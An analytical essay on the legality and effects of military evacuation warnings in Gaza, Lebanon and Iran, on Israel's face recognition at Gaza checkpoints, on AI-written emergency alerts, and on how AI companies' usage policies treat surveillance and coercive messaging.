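The law of war requires effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it (Article 57(2)(c) of Additional Protocol I). The exception mainly covers attacks that depend on surprise. Article 51(2) bans acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. Israel has not ratified the Protocol, but the Red Cross's study of customary law treats both rules as binding on all states. An evacuation warning, unlike a death notice, always announces violence, so both articles can apply to the same message.

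Sara Benabbass and Marten Zwanenburg examine this overlap in the Lieber Institute's *Warnings in Contemporary Conflict* (2026). They rely mainly on the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whom the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. The tribunal required a specific intent to spread terror. Commanders rarely admit to such intent, but judges may infer it from the nature, repetition, circumstances and predictable psychological effect of the acts. The case concerned attacks, but Benabbass and Zwanenburg think the same reasoning should also cover threats.

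The wording of a warning is part of the evidence. A deliberately vague message can suggest that nobody is safe anywhere. A message is also suspect if it implies that civilians lose their legal protection by staying behind, because the law still protects them. The circumstances can be stronger evidence than the wording. If an army knows that people have no safe way out, warns them anyway and takes no other precaution, the warning can do little except frighten them. Dehumanising language from politicians does not break the rule by itself, but it can change how people understand the next warning.

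Lawyers disagree about whether a warning before a lawful attack can itself be unlawful. The tribunal that tried Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs, held that terror does not include legitimate attacks on combatants. That would seem to allow any warning of a strike on a real military target. Benabbass and Zwanenburg reply that Article 51 does not distinguish between lawful and unlawful violence, so the way an army gives a warning can still break the rule. Their view is persuasive at least where the warning is much wider than the attack, as when an army tells a whole city to flee before a lawful strike on one building.

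Article 51(2) bans only threats whose primary purpose is to spread terror, so it is hard to apply to a warning with two purposes. A warning meant mainly to protect civilians does not break this ban, even if it terrifies them and the sender welcomes their fear. A judge therefore has to decide which purpose was the main one, though the sender may never have ranked them. Article 51(2) may also not cover an army that wants people to move and does not care whether they are terrified. A separate rule forbids forcible displacement, but Israel says it gives advance warnings rather than evacuation orders, arguing that it does not force anyone to leave and has no authority over the people it warns.

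A simpler test, based on Nozick's distinction between warnings and threats, is whether the army would attack even if it expected nobody to leave. If it will bomb a weapons store whatever the neighbours do, telling them about the attack is a warning. If it chooses targets partly to make the neighbours leave, its message is closer to a threat.

### Gaza and the map of phones

On 13 October 2023 the Israeli military told everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south of Wadi Gaza within 24 hours. For a million people to do so, almost 700 would have had to cross every minute. The military has used leaflets, phone calls, text messages and social media to warn people in Gaza, and Israel says such notices help civilians avoid danger. Human Rights Watch objects that people in northern Gaza had no safe place to go, no safe route and no adequate shelter. Israel had been bombing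 Gaza since 7 October. Its main ground operations began later that month, and by mid-November its forces controlled most of the north. Many people who went south passed a checkpoint where soldiers used face recognition.

Within days of the order, Israeli officers showed journalists how they were monitoring the evacuation. Screens at the southern command's headquarters in Beersheba displayed a map of Gaza in 620 blocks, each coloured according to what share of its residents had left. The map also marked hospitals, mosques and shelters. It drew on surveillance data, including the locations of more than a million mobile phones, which the system estimated from the towers each phone could reach.

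The military has not published its method, but a simple version would work like this:

people remaining ≈ residents before × phones there now ÷ phones there before

Take an invented block with 10,000 residents, where the system used to find 4,800 phones and now finds 1,200:

10,000 × 1,200 ÷ 4,800 = 2,500

The map would show the block as three-quarters empty, but a phone with a dead battery disappears from the map just as if its owner had left. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, the only power station had stopped for lack of fuel, and the fighting had badly damaged the phone network. If half the phones still in the block were dead, about 5,000 people would be there, twice the estimate. This kind of error is dangerous because it makes an area look safer to bomb than it is.

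The baseline population figures may also have been wrong. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like operational data in the source code of the Israeli military's public evacuation website, apparently left there by mistake. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. For each block, the data also included civilian movements, a running total of attacks and the surnames of the largest extended families. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from, though the data resembled what journalists had described.

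The officers said they used the map to decide what the military could do in an area and which weapons it would use. An officer who sees 2,500 people in a block can postpone a strike or choose a smaller bomb. Another officer, who wants the north empty, can use the same software and read the same number as proof that the last warning moved three people in four and that the rest need more pressure.

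The military certainly used the map to see whether people were leaving. No public evidence shows that it then put more pressure on the blocks that stayed full. Investigators could look for this pattern by checking whether attacks near full blocks rose or fell after each update. The leaked data, which includes totals of attacks and movements, is roughly the kind of record they would need.

The map may not count as AI, since locating and counting phones does not require machine learning and Human Rights Watch does not report that this system used any. It does describe machine learning in other Israeli tools, and thinks that The Gospel, which lists buildings to attack, likely uses it too. Intelligence analysts quoted in the press said that some of those buildings were civilian "power targets", which the military struck to "lead civilians to put pressure on Hamas". Software may therefore have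 proposed some of the buildings named in later warnings. But Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used any of these tools, and there is no evidence that AI wrote the order of 13 October.

### Lebanon in 2024 and 2026

The warnings in Lebanon were often far more specific. At 11:06 pm on 27 September 2024, hours after Israel killed the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah, the Israeli military's Arabic spokesman posted a warning on X for Dahieh, the crowded southern suburbs of Beirut. He told residents to move at least 500 metres from three buildings that he said were near Hezbollah "interests". He included a map for each building, with a red line around the danger zone.

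Amnesty International's *Lebanon/Israel* (2024) compared the maps with the text. One line bore the label "500 meters" but ran only about 135 metres from the building. Because the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius, the difference is larger than it sounds:

(500 ÷ 135)² ≈ 13.7

The real zone was almost fourteen times as large as the one on the map. It contained about 500 buildings, and the map marked 30 of them. A family that trusted the map over the text could have stayed well inside the zone. Strikes that night also hit areas that had received no warning.

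Some residents had no way to act on the warning. Taghreed, who does not use social media, never heard about it. Abir could not carry her sick mother down from the sixth floor, so she laid her on the bathroom floor, and they covered their heads with their arms. One man called the warning "torture" after hearing it on the radio while stuck on the road with his elderly parents.

In the first week of October, the Israeli military also told people in about 118 towns and villages in southern Lebanon to move north of the Awwali River, some 58 kilometres from the border. The messages included no safe route. The military accused Hezbollah of using civilians as human shields. Amnesty International agreed that Hezbollah had to keep fighters and weapons away from populated areas where it could, but thought such broad warnings might be meant to displace people. In Ain Ebel, a mostly Christian village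 on the list, the mayor also got a call from someone who claimed to be from the Israeli military and gave residents about 45 minutes to leave. They fled to the next village, and the Lebanese army and Red Cross later gave about 100 cars safe passage north.

Other warnings probably saved many lives. Sleiman, an architect who studies displacement, describes a satellite image of Haret Hreik, another part of Dahieh, with a red circle around several blocks of flats. It spread through WhatsApp groups on the night of 3 October. By morning the flats were empty, and the strike came two days later. The Beirut Urban Lab counted more than a hundred announced strikes on over 160 buildings that autumn. Comparing deaths in announced and unannounced strikes would best show how much the warnings helped, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

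Many of the people Sleiman describes went only a few streets away, came back after the strike and left again at the next warning. They kept bags packed and car keys ready. Official figures rarely include them among the displaced, so they may get no help. Sleiman argues that repeated warnings without a safe alternative can displace people even before a bomb falls.

The warnings resumed in March 2026 and covered more and more of the country. According to Benabbass and Zwanenburg, they extended to vast areas south of the Litani River, and in May the military declared whole zones south of the Zahrani River, further north, to be combat areas. Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, called for destroying ten buildings in the Beirut suburbs for every Hezbollah drone. A resident who had heard this could reasonably take the next warning as a punishment, although Smotrich did not write the warnings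 and his remark does not prove what the army intended.

No public evidence shows that AI chose the zones, wrote the messages or drew the maps in either year. A person can draw a red circle on a satellite image in a minute. The mistaken radius could equally have come from carelessness, a faulty template or a wish to mislead.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel's coercive purpose is best documented in Iran. On 15 June 2025, two days after Israel began bombing the country, the Israeli military's Persian-language account on X told people to leave the areas around weapons factories and the institutions that supported them. *‘Your Life is at Risk’* (Benson, 2025) quotes an unnamed Israeli security source who said that the evacuation of Tehran was part of a plan "to exert pressure on the regime by evacuating the population". It reports that the evacuation was also meant to spare civilians. Also on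 15 June, Israel's Channel 14 reported that ministers had approved strikes designed to prompt a mass exodus from the capital, according to Iran International's *Israel approves plan aiming to trigger civilian exodus from Tehran* (2025).

The two reports may rest on one anonymous source, so they are weaker evidence than Fedorov's open statement of his two goals. Ministers' public statements partly support them. Amnesty International's *Israel-Iran* quotes the defence minister, Israel Katz, writing on 16 June that the residents of Tehran would "be forced to pay the price" for their rulers' actions. He later denied any intention "to physically harm" them and said they would simply have to leave areas near targets, according to Iran International's *Israel’s Katz says no intent to target civilians*. The statements could both be sincere, since a minister can want people to leave Tehran unhurt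 and also want their flight to hurt the government. If Channel 14 was right that the strikes were meant to cause the flight, the messages were closer to threats than to warnings on Nozick's distinction.

Israel had announced that morning that it would warn neighbourhoods of Tehran and then "demolish buildings" as it had in Beirut, according to *IDF to issue Tehran evacuation notices* (Kahana, 2025). Hours later it told residents to leave part of District 3, in the north of the city. Amnesty International puts the district at about 30 square kilometres and more than 350,000 people, and says the map, shown in a video, was so unclear that Iranian activists redrew it with place names. The warned area included three major hospitals (The New Arab, *Iran's capital Tehran begins evacuation after Israel, Trump warnings*, 2025).

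Katz announced that the state broadcaster, headquartered in the district, was "about to disappear" and that the evacuation of its neighbours had begun (Free Malaysia Today, *Iran state TV and radio ‘about to disappear’, says Israeli defence minister*, 2025). The air force then hit the television station, which the military said gave cover to Iranian military activity (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). A 500-metre zone like those in Beirut would have covered less than 0.8 square kilometres, about one thirty-eighth of the district. The military may have had other targets nearby, but if the station was the main one, a warning for a much smaller area would have protected the people at risk.

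At about 2 am the next day, the military told the hundreds of thousands of residents of District 18 to leave. *Israel sows panic with Tehran eviction orders that echo Gaza and Lebanon* (Maucourant Atallah, 2025) describes the obstacles they faced. Iran bans X and had restricted the internet. Tehran had no public bomb shelters or sirens. Some people turned back after hours in traffic, and others could not find fuel. Families of inmates in Evin prison, on the edge of District 3, asked how a prisoner was supposed to evacuate. Donald Trump had meanwhile posted that "everyone" should leave Tehran, a city of nearly ten million.

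Iran issued warnings of its own. Its armed forces told the residents of Tel Aviv to leave, and a spokesman said that Israel would become "uninhabitable". By the tests that Benabbass and Zwanenburg propose, this was close to a plain threat, since it named no target and offered no way to be safe. Amnesty International reports that it caused far less panic than the warnings in Tehran, largely because Israel had missile defences and shelters. (Many Palestinian citizens of Israel had no shelter, and an Iranian missile killed members of one such family in Tamra.)

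The war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 made the access problem worse. Iran's internet traffic fell by 98% that day, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), and in late April ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) reported that the shutdown had lasted almost two months. On 13 March the Israeli military posted maps of two Tehran neighbourhoods, Villa and Moniriyeh, on X. It addressed the residents as "Dear citizens" and asked them to leave for their own safety, according to Dawn's *Israeli army warns residents of two Tehran areas of imminent strikes* (2026). The wording was gentler than in 2025, but few people in either neighbourhood could have read the post.

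Iran's government said the shutdown protected civilians. Human Rights Watch considers it unlawful, and DW describes how it kept warnings from the people who needed them. The government is to blame for the blackout, but an attacker who knows that a channel is down cannot treat a post on it as an effective warning, at least if a broadcast or leaflets could have reached more people.

Many strikes seem to have come with no usable warning. On the day of the Villa and Moniriyeh maps, an air strike on a police station in Javadieh, a poor district in the south of Tehran, killed five members of one family. Amnesty International's *Deadly US-Israeli Strikes on Densely Populated Tehran Neighbourhoods Must Be Independently Investigated* (2026) examines that strike and two others in the same month. Together they killed at least 41 civilians, and Amnesty found no effective advance warning for any of them.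 Neither the United States nor Israel has confirmed carrying them out. People in Tehran could not assume that a district was safe because no warning had been issued for it.

As in Lebanon, no public evidence shows that Israel used AI to write these warnings or to choose the areas.

### Distrust and forged alerts

*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated in Iran alongside real ones. Iranians already distrusted their own government after decades of lies, and they treated Israeli warnings as suspect by default. They had to work out whether a message was manipulation or a sign of a real strike, often at night and with barely any internet. The article does not estimate how many people saw a forgery or acted on one.

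A few forgeries can do a lot of harm, because leaving home is costly. Let p be the chance that a warning is genuine, L the harm a person expects if she stays and it is, and C the cost of leaving. It makes sense for her to leave if

p × L > C

If a resident thinks ignoring a genuine warning would be ten times as bad as leaving, she should go whenever the chance that a warning is genuine is above 10%. Once she has seen twenty forgeries for every genuine warning, that chance falls to about 5% and staying looks sensible, though the next warning could be genuine.

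The sender can also damage trust. In May 2021 the Israeli military announced on Twitter that ground troops were attacking in Gaza, though none had entered, and corrected this about two hours later. Israeli media reported that the aim was to draw Hamas fighters into tunnels that aircraft could then bomb. The law of war allows such ruses, but civilians read the same accounts to find out where to go, and they can't tell which posts are meant for them.

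### Alerts written by language models

More is known about AI-written alerts in peacetime. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) cites disaster management experts who say that state and local agencies in the United States are probably using generative AI widely, even though most do not permit it. After Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic of where violent winds might strike. He published it because he wanted local people to focus on the risk, but the graphic was wrong.

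Many emergency managers write badly, so they have good reason to want help. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI* (Snair, Miller and Erwin) gives an example of an ammonia leak alert with the instruction to "initiate SIP protocols", which means to stay indoors. A language model can rewrite that in plain words and translate it into several languages within seconds.

People may also trust warnings written by AI. Texas Connect (2025), a University of Texas publication, reports research in which people often found AI-generated emergency messages more credible than human-written ones. Junfeng Jiao, one of the researchers, thinks some people see technology as neutral, and that age makes a large difference. But credibility is useful only if the message is right. The research was also about public safety in general, and people who trust a clear flood alert may still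 distrust an enemy army's warning, however well a model writes it.

A model's reliability depends heavily on whether it has access to official alerts. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, ran 117 frozen cases through a weather assistant built on the language model Claude. An official alert was in force in 69 of them. Without access to the alerts, the model wrongly implied that conditions were calm in 26 of those 69 cases, or 38%. Instructing it to disclose that it lacked this information did not help, and the rate was 45%. When the alerts were supplied, the rate fell to zero.

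The alerts alone did not make the assistant safe. With a neutral prompt, the model raised some alarm in 28 of the 32 cases where there was no alert. With the assistant's normal prompt, it never did. One person labelled all the answers, so a second rater could change the exact percentages, but the gap between zero and 38% is too large to depend on who did the labelling. Someone abroad who asked a chatbot whether her parents' street in Tehran was safe would face the same danger if the chatbot could not see that day's warnings. There is no public evidence that an army has used a language model to write evacuation warnings.

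### What makes a warning protective or coercive

The time that people had to leave varied enormously, even within Beirut.

| Warning | Area | Time before strikes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Gaza, 13 October 2023 | Home to over a million people | 24 hours to leave, with bombing already under way | Human Rights Watch |
| Al-Laylaki and al-Hadath, Beirut, 27 September 2024, 11:06 pm | 500 metres around three buildings | About 90 minutes | Amnesty International |
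| Three Beirut neighbourhoods, 30 September 2024 | Surroundings of residential buildings | 30 minutes | Amnesty International |
| Burj al-Barajneh, Beirut, 3 October 2024, 10:51 pm | Part of a crowded suburb | Minutes | Amnesty International |
| Haret Hreik, Beirut, night of 3 October 2024 | Several blocks of flats | Two days | Sleiman |
| District 18, Tehran, 17 June 2025, about 2 am | Home to hundreds of thousands | About 30 minutes, to strikes somewhere in Tehran | Maucourant Atallah |

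Longer notice is most useful to people who need help to move, such as Abir's mother. But short notice is weak evidence of a coercive purpose, because an army may fear that fighters will escape or move their weapons. In Haret Hreik the military was evidently able to wait two days, which makes it harder to explain why people in other buildings got only minutes of warning.

A warning's precision is better evidence of its purpose. A warning that names one building protects the people in and around it but puts little pressure on a government, because few people have to leave. To empty a city, an army has to warn a much wider area than it intends to hit. An army can have a legitimate reason to warn a wide area if it is about to fight on the ground across all of it, as Israel was in northern Gaza. Israel had no ground troops in Tehran, so that reason did not apply there.

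Providing a safe route restricts an attacking army more than issuing a warning alone, because the army has to hold its fire along a road and may have to let fighters leave among the civilians. Without a route, people are in danger whether they stay or leave, and the warning mainly shifts responsibility for their survival from the army to them. The route also has to suit people who cannot drive or walk far, and the army has to keep taking precautions to protect those who stay.

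Promising people that they may return doesn't weaken the immediate protection a warning gives, so an army that only wants to spare them has little reason to withhold that promise. The first Iranian warning told people to stay away "until further notice". In Gaza, some Israeli ministers called for Palestinians to leave permanently and for Jewish settlements to return. Hundreds of thousands of people went back to the north during the ceasefire of early 2025, many of them to ruins, but nobody who left in October 2023 could have counted on that. This uncertainty makes a warning more coercive and also less protective, because a family that fears it will never get home may stay despite the bombing.

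An evacuation warning's accuracy matters both for protecting people and for coercing them. An army can empty a street once with a false warning, but people who come home to find the street untouched will be slower to leave the next time. A true warning with a wrong map can be worse, because it gives families just outside the marked area a reason to stay.

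## Face recognition in Gaza, from hostage search to detention

In October 2023, Israel warned people to leave northern Gaza. Many of those who left had to walk past Israeli soldiers, and cameras at some checkpoints scanned their faces. The cameras were part of a programme that began as a search for Israeli hostages. Within weeks, soldiers were also using it to pick Palestinians out of the line and detain them.

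Most public information about the programme comes from a March 2024 *New York Times* investigation, which relied heavily on anonymous Israeli officials. Three of them talked because they considered the programme a misuse of Israel's time and resources, according to *The Jerusalem Post*. That gave them a motive to stress its failures, but they also knew about errors that nobody outside the military could have seen.

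### Finding the missing

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, many Israeli families did not know whether their relatives were dead, in hospital or in Gaza. Biometric Update's *Biometrics are helping to identify victims of Hamas attack in Israel* (2023) reports that by 12 October the authorities had formally identified 361 of 854 dead civilians. Corsight, a face recognition company in Tel Aviv, gave its software free to a hospital in Beersheba. Families sent in photographs, which the software compared with pictures of the patients, including some with injured faces.

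A team of volunteers used Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, for a similar purpose. They collected pictures of the attack from Telegram, Twitter and TikTok and compared them with photographs from the government and the families. Within about two weeks they identified around 60 missing people, according to Biometric Update's *Israel is using Amazon Rekognition to locate missing and dead*. They then handed the project to the military because the data they had gathered was too sensitive for civilians to hold.

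Neither project pressured anyone. The hostage search in Gaza affected far more people, because a camera must scan everyone in a fleeing crowd to find a hostage in it.

### From camera to detention

Soon after the attack, officers in Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, received orders to draw up a "hit list" of Hamas members who had taken part. They went through footage from security cameras and videos that Hamas had posted. Soldiers also asked Palestinian prisoners to name people in their communities with links to Hamas, according to The Verge's *Israel quietly rolled out a mass facial recognition program* (2024). Corsight used the photographs to build a search tool for Gaza. Soldiers carried cameras with the software and set up others at checkpoints on the roads south. When the software matched a passer-by's face to one on the list, soldiers could take the passer-by aside for questioning.

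Officers also used Google Photos, a free app. They uploaded photographs of "known persons" and searched the app for the same faces in surveillance images. One officer said that Google's app was better at matching partly hidden faces, but that the military kept Corsight's tool because it was customisable, according to Engadget's *Israel’s military reportedly used Google Photos to identify civilians in Gaza*.

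An officer in Unit 8200 described two kinds of error. Corsight's software struggled with grainy, obscured or injured faces and produced false matches. In other cases, the software correctly identified the people it flagged, but the military had wrongly linked them to Hamas. Better software can reduce the false matches but not the mistaken links to Hamas.

A rough calculation shows how much each error can matter. A British laboratory later tested Corsight's software against a list of 18,000 faces. It recognised 89% of the people who were on the list and wrongly flagged 0.017% of those who were not, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. Suppose that 500,000 people pass a checkpoint and 500 of them are on the list:

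correct matches = 500 × 0.89 = 445

false matches = 499,500 × 0.00017 ≈ 85

Access Now's *Artificial Genocidal Intelligence* cites a reported error rate of 10% for Lavender, a different Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. If one in ten people on the face recognition list also had no link to Hamas, about 45 of the 445 correct matches would lead soldiers to the wrong person. Even perfect software would not prevent those 45 stops, because the error is in the list. Adding the 85 false matches gives 130 wrongful stops out of 530, or about a quarter.

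Conditions in Gaza were probably much worse than in the laboratory. If the false match rate were ten times as high, the software would wrongly flag about 850 people, nearly twice as many as it flagged correctly. No public count shows how many people soldiers detained because of a match, or how many of those matches were wrong.

### The detention of Mosab Abu Toha

On 19 November 2023 the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha was walking south along Salah al-Din Street, Gaza's main highway, with his wife, their three children and his brother-in-law. He hoped to reach Egypt. At a checkpoint, people walked single file past a tank while soldiers pulled some of them out of the line. A soldier called for "the young one with the black backpack holding the red-haired child", he recalls in The New Arab's *Mosab Abu Toha on escaping Israeli terror*.

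Soldiers handcuffed and blindfolded Abu Toha, and he says they beat and interrogated him. They released him after 54 hours, according to *Mosab Abu Toha*, a profile by the Committee to Protect Journalists. Before he left, soldiers told him his interrogation had been a "mistake". He says he has no connection to Hamas, and the military never charged him.

The Times linked his detention to the face recognition programme, and Abu Toha says the soldiers knew his full legal name before he spoke. If so, the software may well have worked as intended and matched his face to the right name. L'Orient Today attributes the mistake partly to unreliable information from Palestinian sources and partly to the soldiers' loose criteria for stopping people. The military's explanation also concerned the accusation. It cited intelligence about "interactions between several civilians and terror organizations" and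 did not mention his face.

This reading is not certain, because the soldiers could have learned his name from an identity card. Four days after his arrest, the UN's humanitarian office reported that soldiers were ordering displaced people to show their identity cards and undergo what appeared to be a face scan, according to an article for the Lieber Institute.

Abu Toha had written for *The New Yorker*, and he credits his release to a campaign by its journalists and other publications. A detainee without that support might have stayed in custody much longer, and nobody would have heard of the error. His case is therefore weak evidence of how often soldiers detained the wrong person, but it shows that one wrong entry on a list could lead to detention.

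### When a purpose is added later

The military first used the cameras in Gaza mainly to search for hostages, though it also wanted to find the attackers almost from the start. After the ground offensive began in late October, it increasingly used them to find anyone with ties to Hamas or other armed groups.

This change required only another list of faces, since the existing cameras and software could be reused. The new list was much less reliable. A family can confirm who a hostage is, and a video of the attack can show what a man did, but a claim that someone has "ties to Hamas" may be based on what a frightened prisoner said.

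The case for looking for the attackers is strong. FDD's *Using Facial Recognition Tools To Identify October 7 Perpetrators* (2026), a memo from an American think tank, estimates that 7,000 Palestinians took part in the attack. It begins with Joshua Mollel, whom armed men seized at Kibbutz Nahal Oz and murdered. More than two years later, nobody had identified his killers. Matching a face from a video of a killing is a reasonable way to start an investigation, but detaining and beating someone because a neighbour may have named him is much harder to defend.

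Access Now, a digital rights group, argues that states can easily abuse peacetime surveillance tools in war, and wants governments to ban mass biometric surveillance. Such a ban could have allowed the hospital project, which checked photographs from families against known patients. But it would have stopped the search for hostages in crowds as well as the search for suspects, since both require scanning everybody.

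A narrower rule could have allowed the hostage search while limiting the harm. A supplier could have required the software to immediately delete any face that didn't match a hostage. A hostage search doesn't need those faces, but a search for suspects is more useful if it keeps them, because a stranger may be added to the list later. A request to drop the requirement would therefore have warned the supplier that the purpose was changing. Nothing public suggests that Corsight imposed such a requirement.

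### Who gained and who paid

Detention is coercion even on the narrow definition, because soldiers use force. This case therefore does not raise the dispute over whether a truthful death notice can coerce a mother. A mistake here also causes immediate physical harm.

Face recognition could help the hostages and their families, but it harmed the Palestinians whom the cameras scanned. A Russian mother at least got news of her son, and a warning could save the life of the resident it frightened, so a defender of those messages can say that the people under pressure also benefited. In Gaza, a defender has to argue that the benefit to one group justified the harm to another, who had no say and could not avoid the cameras without staying in a war zone.

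The programme in Gaza had two purposes, helping hostages and coercing suspects, but most matches served only one of them. The exception is a suspect who knows where hostages are. Finding him could help the hostages because soldiers would detain and question him, so that match would be a dual-intent deployment in the full sense. This may be the best argument for connecting the two searches, but the published accounts do not seem to mention any hostage whom the programme located, either directly or through a detainee.

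### What Google, Corsight and the military said

Google told reporters that Photos is a free product that groups similar faces to help people find old pictures, and that it "does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs". That is true, but the officers supplied the identities themselves by uploading photographs of known people. When the app grouped a face from a checkpoint with one of those photographs, the officers had a name for it.

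The Intercept's *Google Won’t Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software* (2024) cited a Google Photos rule, headed "Dangerous and Illegal Activities", against using the product to promote goods, services, information or anything else that causes people "serious and immediate harm". A Google spokesman, Joshua Cruz, would not explain how the rule applied to the military's use and did not answer repeated follow-up questions.

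It is less clear than the article suggests that the rule applies. Beating a detainee is serious and immediate harm, but an officer who privately sorts photographs is not obviously "promoting" anything. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch said whether the rule applied depended on how Google interpreted the words, but she expected Google to end this use of its product because it had a responsibility not to contribute to human rights abuses. There seem to be no reports that Google closed an account, changed the rule or investigated.

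Corsight said even less. It did not respond to The Verge, and it declined to comment for Biometric Update's *Wars prompt questions for facial recognition providers, and obscure the answers*, which raised the question of whether its contract was for finding hostages or terrorists. In October 2023 Aaron Ashkenazi, the founder of Awz Ventures, one of Corsight's main investors, wrote that his fund was giving Israel the tools "to stop these evil terrorists in their tracks". Corsight may therefore have welcomed the use of its technology to find terrorists, but an investor's article does not establish what the company agreed to.

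The Israeli military refused to discuss its activity in Gaza or its intelligence capabilities. It said it carries out necessary operations while "making significant efforts to minimize harm to the uninvolved population". It did not explain how it checked a match before soldiers acted on it.

### What a free product hides from its maker

Clearview vetted its accounts, so it knew that each user was a Ukrainian official, and users gave a reason for each search. Google Photos is open to the public and doesn't require a reason. An officer looking for suspects uses the same search as a parent looking for holiday pictures, so Google can't tell them apart from the search alone. Google might be able to detect an account full of checkpoint photographs, but only by inspecting private albums on a scale that most users would hate. EFF, an American digital rights group, calls Photos a general-purpose service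 and has asked the companies to clarify their roles.

This explains why Google might not have known before March 2024, but not why it stayed silent afterwards. Google sold cloud services to the Israeli government under the Project Nimbus contract, so it could have asked officials there. Closing the accounts would have done little, because officers could open new ones, but Google could at least have said whether its rule allowed the practice.

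A paid contract does not guarantee that a supplier can see more of how its services are used. A researcher quoted in the Asser Institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* criticised Google for acknowledging that it could not regularly screen how Israel used its services under the Nimbus contract.

Amazon may have known more, because the Israeli military told it in early 2024 that it wanted to use Rekognition on photographs of Palestinians, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. In November 2026 *The Guardian* reported, from leaked documents, that the military had uploaded 3.5 million of these photographs to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv early in the war. The military had reportedly used Rekognition to identify both hostages and suspects. Volunteers had used the same service to find missing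 Israelis in October 2023.

Amazon's cloud division replied that it has no "visibility" into what customers run on its servers. That could be true of individual searches, but if the documents are accurate, the customer had told Amazon that the general purpose was face recognition. Even so, Amazon could not have known from that whether the next match would lead to a hostage's rescue or someone's detention.

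The documents do not show that Rekognition led to any particular detention, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. The Israeli news site ynet reported that it is unclear whether the uploaded pictures came from the checkpoints in Gaza. The military declined to comment on its contracts.

Corsight has meanwhile found customers in Britain. In January 2026 it emerged that the company was a subcontractor for the government's face recognition vans, according to National Herald's *UK facial recognition rollout linked to Israeli tech used in Gaza*. Essex Police had stopped using Corsight's software after August 2025 because of possible bias and inaccuracy, and an audit by the data protection regulator made that decision public (Computer Weekly, *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*).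 The force started using it again in April 2026, and Corsight reports no false matches in 353,000 scans. The laboratory's error rate would have produced about 60, so the police were presumably using a stricter threshold or a shorter list. Nobody seems to have carried out a comparable audit of the checkpoints in Gaza.

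## What AI companies' usage policies say

Google never explained how its rule on "serious and immediate harm" applied to the officers who used Google Photos in Gaza. Companies that sell language models publish longer usage policies, and they have more reason to, because a model can write the message that reaches a soldier's mother. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) compares these policies with model cards, where developers also list uses that a model is not suited to. Unlike the policies, model cards are not legally binding.

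The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry on a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, from December 2024, is much shorter. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers a family of models that customers can download and run themselves. Writer's *Acceptable use policy* comes from a smaller developer that sells generative AI to businesses and individuals.

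### What the clauses depend on

The four larger companies cover much of the same ground, but they differ most on manipulation and military use.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta (Llama 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | Bans false content, fake accounts and hidden sponsors | Bans political campaigning, election interference and "demobilization activities" | Bans several kinds of misleading claim | Bans disinformation and fake engagement |
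| Manipulation | Bans products that use manipulative techniques to impair decisions | Bans manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities | No separate clause | No separate clause |
| Intimidation | Banned | Banned | Banned | Bans harassment, abuse and threats |
| Surveillance | Bans tracking people without consent, including by face recognition | Bans face databases without consent and live identification in public | Bans tracking people without consent | Bans handling private information without a legal right |
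| Military use | Bans weapons work and battlefield management | Bans weapons work; national security uses need approval | No clause | Bans uses related to "military" and "warfare" |

Some of these bans depend on the output's content. For example, Anthropic forbids misleading information about people and events, and a reviewer who knows the facts can apply that rule by reading the text.

Other clauses depend on the user's purpose. Anthropic forbids compiling a dossier on someone "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm", and four of Google's five clauses on misleading activity apply only if the user acts "in order to deceive". None of the four companies explains what happens when a user has two purposes and the policy prohibits only one of them. The law of war does have a test for mixed purposes, since it bans threats whose primary purpose is to terrify civilians.

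OpenAI's approval rule covers "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes", so in practice it depends largely on the kind of customer. Anthropic, by contrast, says its rules do not exclude any industry or line of business as such.

A few clauses depend on what happens to the recipient. Anthropic forbids shaming, humiliating or intimidating people, and OpenAI forbids exploiting their vulnerabilities. These clauses come closest to covering coercion in the broad sense, but the developer rarely sees the recipient.

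### A true death notice under each policy

Suppose an official in a government at war asks a language model to write to the mother of a dead enemy soldier. The notice gives the soldier's name, the date and place of his death, and the morgue where she can collect his body. Everything in it is true, and the defence ministry signs it. The official says in his request that he hopes the news will turn families against the war.

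Anthropic's rules on disinformation and deceptive campaigns would not cover this letter, because it is accurate and openly signed. It is also hard to call the letter intimidation, since it is polite and contains no threat. The closest clause bans products or services that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". That clause probably does not apply either, because the letter gives the mother accurate information and does not hurry her into anything, though one could argue that the ministry is using her grief to impair her judgment.

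Anthropic's policy treats the search that came before the letter differently. It lists face recognition among the forbidden kinds of tracking, with no exception for humanitarian work. On a plain reading, a ministry could use Claude, Anthropic's model, to write to the dead man's family in the hope of causing dissent, but not to identify him from his face, even if it only wanted to tell them he had died.

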